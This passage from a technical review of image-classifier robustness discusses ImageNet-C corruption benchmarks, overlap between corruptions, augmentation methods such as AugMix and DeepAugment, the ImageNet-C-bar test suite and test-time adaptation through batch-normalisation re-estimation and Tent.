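Later experiments confirm the trade-off for networks that become robust to high-frequency corruptions. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring values in a network's first layer instead of adding noise to the training images. The penalty lowered errors on all the high-frequency corruptions but raised them on low-frequency ones such as fog. Sun and colleagues studied networks trained on Gaussian noise whose predictions are guaranteed not to change if the image changes by less than a certain amount. That amount shrank by up to 54% under the low-frequency corruptions.

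However, the loss on fog can be avoided. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started from an already trained ResNet-50 and added noise to only half of each batch of training images. Saikia and colleagues list a Corruption Error of 66 on fog and 70 on contrast for Rusak's speckle-noise network, compared with 66 and 71 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The clean half of each batch may have preserved the network's use of fine detail. But the file format could be part of the reason, because these scores come from the official JPEG files, on which Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network also lost nothing on fog.

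Adversarial training on the full ImageNet did far more damage. Saikia and colleagues' figures imply an error of about 97% on fog for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 54% for the ordinary network. Its error on Gaussian noise rose from 71% to about 81%. The frequency account correctly predicts that error rises more on fog than on noise, but it doesn't predict any rise on noise. The adversarially trained network also makes nearly twice as many errors on clean images, which probably accounts for much of the increase on corrupted ones.

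Training on low-frequency corruptions can also help, despite the fog noise result. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, and it improved on fog, frost and brightness without losing accuracy on clean images. It also improved on some kinds of noise, which a strict division by frequency wouldn't predict.

The account is weakest as a general guide to improving robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They measured how well each network recognised images containing only low or only high frequencies. Performance on the low-frequency images had no meaningful relation to average robustness across the 48 networks, while some ability to use high frequencies was associated with better results. This suggests that pushing networks towards low frequencies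 won't make them robust in general. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues likewise found no single measure, Fourier-based or otherwise, that consistently explained robustness. The trade-off on individual corruptions can still hold, because gains on noise and losses on fog can cancel in an average.

Two corruptions can also affect a network differently for reasons unrelated to frequency. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested a network that relies mainly on edges. It kept more of its accuracy than the baseline under JPEG compression, even at high severities. Under pixelation, it did better than the baseline at low severities but worse at high ones, where the blocks break up the outlines of objects.

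### Training on one corruption and testing on another

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure shared weaknesses directly, without looking at spectra. They train three copies of a network: an ordinary one, one on images with corruption A, and one on images with corruption B. For each network m they compute a robustness score R, its accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is then

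$$O_{A,B}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_B^{m_A}-R_B^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_B^{m_B}-R_B^{\mathrm{std}}}+\frac{R_A^{m_B}-R_A^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_A^{m_A}-R_A^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where std is the ordinary network. The first fraction compares how much training on A helps on B with how much training on B itself helps. The second fraction makes the same comparison with A and B swapped. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means no benefit on balance.

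The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Network | Clean (%) | Corruption A (%) | Corruption B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Trained on A | 80 | 72 | 54 |
| Trained on B | 80 | 64 | 72 |

All three clean accuracies are equal, so they cancel out. Training on corruption B raises accuracy on B by 24 points, and training on A raises it by 6, which is 0.25 of that gain. Training on A raises accuracy on A by 32 points, and training on B raises it by 24, which is 0.75 of that gain. The overlapping score is the average of the two fractions, 0.5.

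The average doesn't show that training on B helps with A much more than training on A helps with B. Setting negative results to 0 also loses information. If training on noise lowers accuracy on fog and training on fog doesn't change accuracy on noise, the pair scores 0, the same as two unrelated corruptions.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The results were very similar for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG overlapped significantly, which agrees with the frequency account, because they all damage fine texture.

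Laugros and colleagues then split the benchmark into two groups. The first contained the corruptions with the highest overlaps, which were the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. The second contained the other seven. Four training methods designed or known to improve ImageNet-C scores all helped more on the first group. DeepAugment, for example, lowered the average Corruption Error by 22 points there and by 10 on the second. Laugros and colleagues attribute this difference to the benchmark's imbalance. That is plausible for methods whose designers used ImageNet-C as a guide, but one of the four trains directly on noise and would do well on noise whatever the benchmark contained.

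The score also shows that two new corruptions, a uniform border around the image and a uniform square covering part of it, don't overlap with any of ImageNet-C's 15. Three of the four methods made networks worse on both. DeepAugment, for example, raised the Corruption Error from 53 to 60 on borders and from 63 to 72 on squares.

### Forty corruptions in six categories

In a second paper, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, extended the method to 40 corruptions. They described each one by a list of its overlapping scores with all 40, and used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group corruptions with similar lists. They raised the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group passed 0.5, which happened at six. Five of the groups have an obvious theme:

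- spatial transformations
- blurs
- changes in lighting
- fine-grain artefacts, including noise
- colour distortions

The sixth group is a mixture of corruptions that overlap much less than those in the other five. The number of groups therefore depends on the cutoff and on the 40 candidate corruptions, and Laugros and colleagues expect that more candidates would split up the mixed group.

Their check on the categories is more convincing than the clustering because it uses different networks. They measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on each corruption. Fifteen of the models were trained with methods that might affect robustness, and six were ordinary counterparts. Across the models, losses on two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. A model that handles one blur well will probably handle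 another well, but its result on blur barely predicts how it handles a colour change.

The clustering separates noise from blur, though the two overlap. This refines the frequency account, which suggests that they should behave alike. In Yin and colleagues' results, too, training with Gaussian noise helped a lot on glass blur but slightly hurt on motion blur.

### What the average counts more than once

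A correlation of 0.67 is well short of 1, so a second blur still adds some information. A standard formula estimates how much. If n tests vary equally and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent tests:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.67, the four blurs in ImageNet-C are equivalent to about 1.3 independent tests, and the three noises are too. Together they make up seven of the 15 corruptions, which the mCE weights equally. By contrast, only elastic transform moves parts of the image around, and none of the 15 mainly changes colour.

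How similar corruptions are counted can change which training method looks better. The next table uses the Corruption Errors that Saikia and colleagues list for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on speckle noise and one on images repainted in the style of artworks. The last column averages the errors on the three noises and counts the average as one corruption.

| Training | Average of 3 noises | Average of other 12 | mCE | Average with noise counted once |
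|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Speckle noise | 51.0 | 72.8 | 68.3 | 71.1 |
| Repainted images | 67.0 | 69.9 | 69.3 | 69.7 |

Training on speckle noise gives a better mCE than training on the repainted images, but nearly three quarters of its gain over ordinary training comes from the three noise corruptions. If those three are counted as one corruption, training on the repainted images gives the better mCE.

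One reply is that noise and blur deserve the extra weight because cameras produce them so often. That would fit Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness, and noise and blur may well account for most of the corruption in phone photos taken at night. Laugros and colleagues assert that robustness to blur is no more valuable than robustness to changes in lighting, but give no evidence about how often blur or lighting changes occur.

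The weights in ImageNet-C aren't based on such evidence either. Noise makes up a fifth of the score because the benchmark has three noise functions, whether or not a fifth of damaged photographs are noisy. Someone who knows how often noise occurs can average the related corruptions within each category, then choose and state a weight for each category. Of the two networks in the table, the one trained with speckle noise does better if noise gets more than about 15% of the weight, and the one trained on repainted images does better if it gets less.

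A benchmark should keep some overlapping corruptions. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the benchmark, but that would leave one kind of blur to represent all of them. Their later experiments suggest that a benchmark predicts accuracy on natural test sets better when it includes several corruptions per category, in equal numbers.

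## Training augmentations that resemble the test

The ImageNet-C rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, so anyone who wants a better score has to train on something else and hope the benefit carries over. Early experiments gave conflicting results about whether it does.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50-type networks to sort images into 16 categories, such as dog and car. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on black and white salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, even though the two look much alike to people. Training on a wider range of distortions hardly helped. A network trained on eight distortions, with one of the two noises left out,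 had an accuracy of 11 to 14% on the missing noise, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Two years later, Rusak and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They trained a ResNet-50 further on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and its average accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy on impulse noise, the ImageNet-C corruption most like salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%.

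### Why the noise experiments disagreed

Rusak and colleagues point to the much stronger noise in the 2018 experiments. Salt-and-pepper noise there replaced up to 95% of the pixels, while ImageNet-C's impulse noise replaces at most 27% of the colour values. The 2018 experiments also turned images grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which makes the same amount of noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture.

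Strength is probably not the whole explanation, because a standard deviation of 0.5 is already more than ImageNet-C uses at severity 5. The training differed too. Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights and used about a fifth of the ImageNet training images. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, used the whole training set, and left half the images in each batch clean. They also tried starting from random weights, which worked less well. Neither team changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

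A comparison with Ford and colleagues' noise training is better controlled, because both teams used the Inception-v3 design and the official JPEG test files. Ford's network gained less than 4 points on Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained theirs with their own method, using noise of standard deviation 0.4, and it gained 19 points (from 42.0% to 60.8%). Ford's team had trained from scratch, added noise to every image and drawn its strength at random between zero and a maximum. So JPEG compression doesn't necessarily remove most of the benefit of noise training, though it did for Ford's network.

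The benefit varies by corruption. In the ResNet-50 trained with noise of 0.5, accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 45% to 55% on pixelation, but stayed the same on brightness and contrast and fell slightly on fog, roughly as the frequency account predicts. Training on the five noise strengths that ImageNet-C uses, which matches the test more closely, gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but lower accuracy on the 12 other corruptions (45.2% against 47.1%).

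Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of 0.5 by comparing results on ImageNet-C itself, but the distortion is probably small because they tuned only one number. They put brackets around any overall score from a network that had trained on one of the test corruptions. They also trained a comparison network on speckle noise, which the rules allow, and it reached 46.4% on the whole benchmark, ahead of nearly every earlier method for ResNet-50.

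### Learning the worst noise

If ordinary noise helps, noise designed to cause errors might help more. Adversarial noise training, also from Rusak and colleagues, uses a second, very small network, the generator, to produce it:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta_\phi)),\,y\big)\big]$$

L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. The generator's weights φ are adjusted to raise the loss, and the classifier's weights θ to lower it. Training goes as follows:

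1. The generator takes in random Gaussian numbers and turns them into a noise pattern δ. A fixed limit on the total size of δ prevents it from simply drowning the image.
2. The generator trains for a while against the current classifier.
3. The classifier trains on batches that are half clean. Another 30% of each batch has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle them.
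4. Every third of a pass through the training set, a new generator starts from scratch and replaces the old one.

Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, the generator does not use the image to which its noise will be added. In the basic version it also treats each pixel separately, so it can learn only which colour values to add and how often. Even so, it takes less learned noise than Gaussian noise to make an ordinary ResNet-50 err. The median amount needed corresponds to a typical change per colour value of about 0.04 for learned noise and 0.10 for Gaussian noise, on a scale from 0 to 1.

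A second version correlates the noise across blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, producing small clumps that look a little like snow. It does better on the snow corruption than the basic version, 39% against 36%. It is also the fairer leaderboard entry, because Rusak and colleagues concede that the basic version overfits to the benchmark's noise family.

The 3-by-3 version of learned noise averages 50.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.4% for training with plain Gaussian noise. This gain comes from the noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions, the two methods are about level, at 47.0% and 47.1% respectively.

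### Repainting, mixing and breaking images

Other methods change the training images in ways that seem unrelated to the test. Stylized ImageNet, for example, replaces their textures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks and people on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people picked one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 96% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time.

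Stylized-ImageNet redraws every ImageNet training image once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, to make texture useless as a clue. The style-transfer method, AdaIN, passes the photograph and the painting through a network, gives the photograph's features the same average and spread as the painting's, and converts the result back into an image. Outlines mostly survive, but brushstrokes replace textures such as fur.

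The repainting removes local clues. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels has a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ordinary ImageNet but 10% on the repainted version. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images alone classified images by shape 81% of the time, but its clean top-1 accuracy was only 60.2%. Training on repainted and ordinary images together brought that back to 74.6%, and the leaderboard lists this joint version. Style transfer was still in use in 2025, when *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* applied it to synthetic images.

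AugMix takes simple edits, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing an image (reducing its number of colour levels), and blends the results. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Make three copies of the photograph x. Apply between one and three randomly chosen edits to each, at random strengths.
2. Average the three copies, using random weights w that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original photograph, using a random proportion m.
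4. Repeat the whole process to get a second, different version.

Each of the two versions is therefore

$$x_{\mathrm{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

where chain stands for the edits applied to one copy. Long chains of edits can wreck an image, and the blending keeps the result close to the original. AugMix also adds a term to the loss:

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big)$$

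p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives to the labels for the original and the two altered versions, and M is their average. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The added term is zero if the network gives the same probabilities for all three images, and λ sets its weight.

To keep the test corruptions out of training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed edits to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. But they kept posterizing, and Rusak and colleagues noticed that a posterized image looks a lot like a heavily compressed JPEG.

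On small images, most of AugMix's improvement comes from the varied edits. A Wide ResNet with standard training has an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C. Training with random chains of edits, without blending, lowers this to 17.0%. Adding blending lowers it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowers it to 11.2%. On ImageNet, the edits account for less than half of the improvement. They lower the mCE from 80.6 to 76.1 on their own, while full AugMix reaches 68.4 in the same experiments.

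DeepAugment, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020), distorts training images by passing them through deliberately damaged neural networks. It uses two networks that output images, one built to compress pictures and one to sharpen low-resolution ones. As a photograph passes through, the program randomly sets some of the network's weights to zero, reverses their sign or shuffles them, and alters the signals between layers in similar ways. The resulting picture is distorted but still recognisable. Each network produces one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies along with the originals.

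A method's name, or even how it works, is an unreliable guide to which test corruptions it resembles. The sharpening network alone lowers the Corruption Error on pixelation from 77 to 46, while the compression network alone lowers it only to 63. This may be because a broken sharpening network leaves blocky artefacts that prepare a classifier for pixelation. But by the same reasoning the compression network should help with JPEG, where the error is 78 with it and 77 without it.

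### The ResNet-50 leaderboard

By 2020 the mCE for ResNet-50 had fallen from 76.7 to 53.6. The table lists the published scores, with Corruption Errors averaged within each family. The scores for adversarial noise come from Rusak and colleagues, and the rest come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 |
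| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| Adversarial noise (3 by 3) | 63 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 |

More than 60% of the improvement from training with adversarial noise comes from the three noise corruptions. AugMix does better than adversarial noise training on the other corruptions, although its mCE is worse. DeepAugment and AugMix combine well, partly because AugMix helps with blur, where DeepAugment is weaker.

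This leaderboard is now mostly of historical interest, but the gains were large for their time. ResNeXt-101, a much bigger network than ResNet-50, had an mCE of 51.7 after training on about a billion Instagram photographs. The combined augmentations brought a ResNet-50 within two points of that using only the standard ImageNet photographs, and lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 to 44.5.

### Shifted copies that look like motion blur

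AugMix helps a lot with blur even though it contains no blur. To see why, Mintun and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of edit, overlaying several randomly edited copies of each image as AugMix does. Geometric edits such as shifting helped a great deal with motion blur, while colour edits didn't help at all.

Motion blur averages pixels along a line. Overlaying copies of a photograph shifted sideways by, for example, 0, 2 and 4 pixels does the same more coarsely. AugMix explicitly excludes blur, but it produces something close to motion blur whenever it blends shifted copies.

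The AugMix paper's ImageNet results fit this explanation. Random edits without blending barely changed the Corruption Error on motion blur (from 84 to 82) or zoom blur (from 80 to 81), while AugMix lowered both to 66. AugMix also adds a consistency term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blending, but it is hard to see why consistency alone would help so much more with these two corruptions than with most others.

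### Minimal sample distance

To test the idea beyond one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how closely a training scheme resembles a corruption. They describe each image change t by its average effect on the internal features of a network:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The inner function, written with a hat, gives the values in the last hidden layer of a network trained in the ordinary way on clean images. Two changes that affect these values similarly count as similar, even if their code has nothing in common. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

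$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where A is a large sample of the changes that the scheme can produce, 100,000 in their experiments, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption.

Suppose there are only two features and the corruption is at (3, 4). A scheme that produces changes at (0, 0), (−5, 2) and (3, 3) has a minimal sample distance of 1, because the closest change, (3, 3), is 1 away from the corruption. Moving the other two farther away would not affect this distance.

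A small experiment supports using the minimum distance rather than the distance between averages, even though the minimum ignores how rarely the closest change turns up in training. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew steadily as that share fell, so it would have predicted the error poorly.

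They then took nine of the edits used in AugMix, trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets, and compared its distance from each CIFAR-10-C corruption with its error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 would mean that distance and error put the networks in the same order. The correlation was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90. The three exceptions were pixelation at 0.35, JPEG at 0.33 and brightness at 0.27.

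Variety could explain some of this correlation. A subset with more edits produces a wider variety of images, so its closest change will tend to be closer to every corruption, and variety might help for reasons unrelated to resemblance. But individual edits have more specific effects. Adding solarize, which like impulse noise puts bright pixels in odd places, shortens the distance to impulse noise and hardly changes the distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts shortens the distance to motion blur instead, with little change in the distance to impulse noise.

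A further experiment by Mintun and colleagues is better evidence, because it varies how closely the augmentations resemble the test while keeping their number the same. They drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed selections. A network trained on about 100 of the closest augmentations already did better than one trained on the full range, but only by about 1 point. Networks trained on the most distant augmentations did about 5 points worse. A network evidently needs some augmentations that resemble the test, but not many.

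### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to a person.
2. They assembled 100,000 trial suites of ten corruptions each. In every suite, the average error of an ordinary network was within 1 point of its error on ImageNet-C.
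3. For each corruption in a suite, they measured the distance in feature space to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
4. They ranked the 30 by how much each contributed to the distance on average over repeated runs, and kept the top ten.

Matching the difficulty matters because the strongest distortions also tend to be the most distant, so a search for distance alone would have found the hardest images. The researchers settled the procedure before looking at results for any special training method, so they didn't pick corruptions to put any of them at a disadvantage. The final ten corruptions include sparkles, concentric waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and ripples like those seen through water.

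The table shows average top-1 errors for ResNet-50. The last two columns give the improvement over standard training on each suite. AutoAugment searches for the combinations of edits that give the best accuracy on clean images.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Rise | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | – | – |
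| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 7.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Unlike standard training, every special training method does worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. AugMix and Patch Gaussian score about the same on ImageNet-C but differ by more than 4 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

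The rise in error can mislead on its own, though. Error rises by 7.3 points both for Patch Gaussian and for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, but Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage over standard training. The combination keeps more than half of a much larger advantage and is still the best method in the table.

File format also explains part of Patch Gaussian's fall. Mintun and colleagues corrupted their images in memory, which makes noise training look more effective on ImageNet-C than it does with the official files. On those files, a ResNet-50 trained with Patch Gaussian has an error of about 56%, so it had a smaller advantage to lose.

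Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to their design or to more training data, to check whether the new suite is harder for any robust network even when its difficulty is matched for an ordinary one. Two did slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 1.1 points for a network trained on Instagram photographs and 0.1 for another. The other three did better by 2.3 to 3.4 points, so only the methods built on augmentation did consistently worse.

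The theory has trouble explaining Stylized ImageNet. Its repainted photographs don't look like any of the 15 corruptions, yet about two thirds of the gain from training on them disappears on the new suite. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mainly helps against damage to fine detail, which is rarer in that suite. If so, a method can fit a benchmark without producing images that resemble the benchmark's.

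### How much of the gain carries over

However, AugMix and DeepAugment still beat standard training on corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C, by 5.3 and 6.7 points respectively. Mintun and colleagues make this point and see it as grounds for optimism. They also note that the broader schemes hold up better, as we would expect if a wide range of changes is more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption.

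The results for individual corruptions are less encouraging. More than 80% of DeepAugment's gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from two of the ten corruptions, blue noise and a single repeating wave. AugMix gets nearly half of its gain from blue noise alone. Mintun and colleagues admit that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and may have entered the suite because their distance measure failed. On "inverse sparkles", even DeepAugment and AugMix combined improve on standard training by only about 2 points.

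A slightly different choice of ten corruptions could have led to a different conclusion. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, standard training, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have nearly the same error (57.4%, 57.3% and 57.2%). AugMix's error is still lower, at 54.3%.

More of the gain carries over to new corruptions on small images. Mintun and colleagues built a matching suite for CIFAR-10, on which AugMix lowers the error from 27.1% to 16.0%. On CIFAR-10-C it lowers the error from 27.0% to 11.1%, so about 70% of the gain carries over, compared with about 60% on ImageNet. Patch Gaussian keeps about a third of its gain, but it does much worse than standard training on one of the new corruptions. When the colour channels are slightly misaligned, as happens with a cheap lens, its error is 59.5%, compared with 42.9% for standard training.

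## Adapting a model to corruption at test time

Test-time adaptation changes a network using the corrupted images it has to classify, but not their labels. Augmentation happens earlier, before anyone knows which corruptions will appear. The simplest form of test-time adaptation only corrects some averages stored in the network, without any training.

### Re-estimating the stored averages

A network like ResNet-50 turns an image into many channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Batch normalisation layers rescale every channel:

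$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from each batch of images. At test time it normally uses fixed values from the training set, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

These stored values don't fit corrupted images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and low contrast changes these to 1 and 0.2. Normalising with the stored values then gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 (before γ and β), but the later layers were trained with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Computing μ and σ from the low-contrast images restores that mean and standard deviation.

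Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the values separately for each of the 75 conditions in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 pretrained networks in a standard software library also improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE.

The 62.2 comes from using all 50,000 images of a condition at once. With fewer images the estimates are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the stored values:

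$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\mathrm{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\mathrm{test}}$$

They blend the variances in the same way. Here n is the number of test images, and the formula weights the stored values as if they came from N images. The table gives ResNet-50's mCE for several combinations of n and N.

| Test images (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
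| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Estimating the batch normalization statistics mostly from a single test image makes ResNet-50 worse than AlexNet, but giving that image a small weight alongside the training statistics still lowers the mCE by 5 points. One image can help because it supplies a value for each channel at every position. The single-image version also follows the ImageNet-C rule that a model must treat each image separately. Using 32 images gives most of the benefit. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, independently found that about that many are enough for a large gain, with their ResNet-50's accuracy rising from 39.2% to 48.7%.

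### How much of the loss is recoverable

The adaptation leaves every learned weight unchanged. If the network then recognises a frog it had missed, the necessary information must have survived the corruption, and the network must already have had features that could detect it. Part of the error on ImageNet-C therefore comes from badly scaled activations rather than missing information.

ResNet-50 loses 37 points of accuracy between clean and corrupted images, and correcting the means and variances recovers 11.5 of them, a little under a third. Schneider and colleagues' claim that differences in means and variances can explain most of the loss therefore seems too strong. Changing the weights may recover some of the remaining loss, and some may not be recoverable by any method.

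All 15 corruptions benefit, but not equally. These are ResNet-50's average errors by family:

| Family | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3 | 58.4 | 14.9 |
| Digital | 54.4 | 41.5 | 12.8 |
| Weather | 53.9 | 43.8 | 10.0 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 55.7 | 9.2 |

Blur benefits least, perhaps because it removes fine detail, which no rescaling can bring back.

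The shift in the stored values is also a useful warning sign, because measuring it requires no labels. Schneider and colleagues computed the distance between the training and re-estimated values and found that it rose with the error rate. Within each corruption family, they fitted a straight line to the validation corruption and used it to predict the error on the test corruptions. The predictions were off by about 6 to 7 points for noise and digital corruptions and 11 for blur and weather. That is accurate enough to detect a large rise in error, but not to choose between two similar models.

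### Where re-estimation doesn't help

Re-estimation needs images that share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The images also need to cover a mix of classes. If a camera sees only dogs for an hour, the new averages will reflect the dogs as much as the weather.

The method also does nothing for networks without batch normalisation. With GroupNorm or Fixup instead, ResNet-50 had an mCE of about 72, which is better than the batch-normalised version without adaptation but 10 points worse than that version with adaptation. Vision Transformers normalise each image separately, so they have no stored averages to correct.

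Very large training sets seem to remove the need for adaptation. Adaptation lowered the mCE of the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs by only 0.1, and it raised the mCE of a larger version from 45.7 to 47.3. Adaptation also failed on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, where the error stayed above 99%.

### Learning from confident predictions

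Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, re-estimates the averages and then also trains the network on the test images. Without labels, it needs some other quantity to improve, and it uses the entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

where p with the subscript c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is low when the network is confident. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. On corrupted images, confident predictions are right more often, so making the network more confident might also make it more accurate.

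For each batch of 64 ImageNet images, Tent does the following:

1. Compute μ and σ for every batch normalisation layer from the current batch.
2. Predict the labels. These predictions count towards the score.
3. Adjust γ and β by one small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. All other weights stay fixed.
4. Go on to the next batch with the new γ and β.

γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's weights, and restricting the training to them matters. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues updated all the weights, the network never did better than with no adaptation. Tent also needs batches, since a network can trivially lower the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to its current favourite.

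Tent reached an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for re-estimation alone in the same experiments. Tent seems to do more than undo the corruption. Re-estimation moved the network's internal features closer to those of clean images, whereas Tent moved them in a different direction, closer to the features of a network trained on the test images with their correct labels.

A network that adapts using its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes. If it confidently misclassifies a foggy image of a frog, Tent makes it more confident in the wrong label. Nam and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and found that the calibration error tripled during adaptation. On one hard task, adapting from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

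### Corruptions in a stream

The Tent experiments on ImageNet-C restarted from the original network for each corruption and severity. In a deployed camera, the network isn't reset this way and receives no signal when rain turns to fog. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed a test in which the corruptions follow one another and the network keeps its changes from one to the next.

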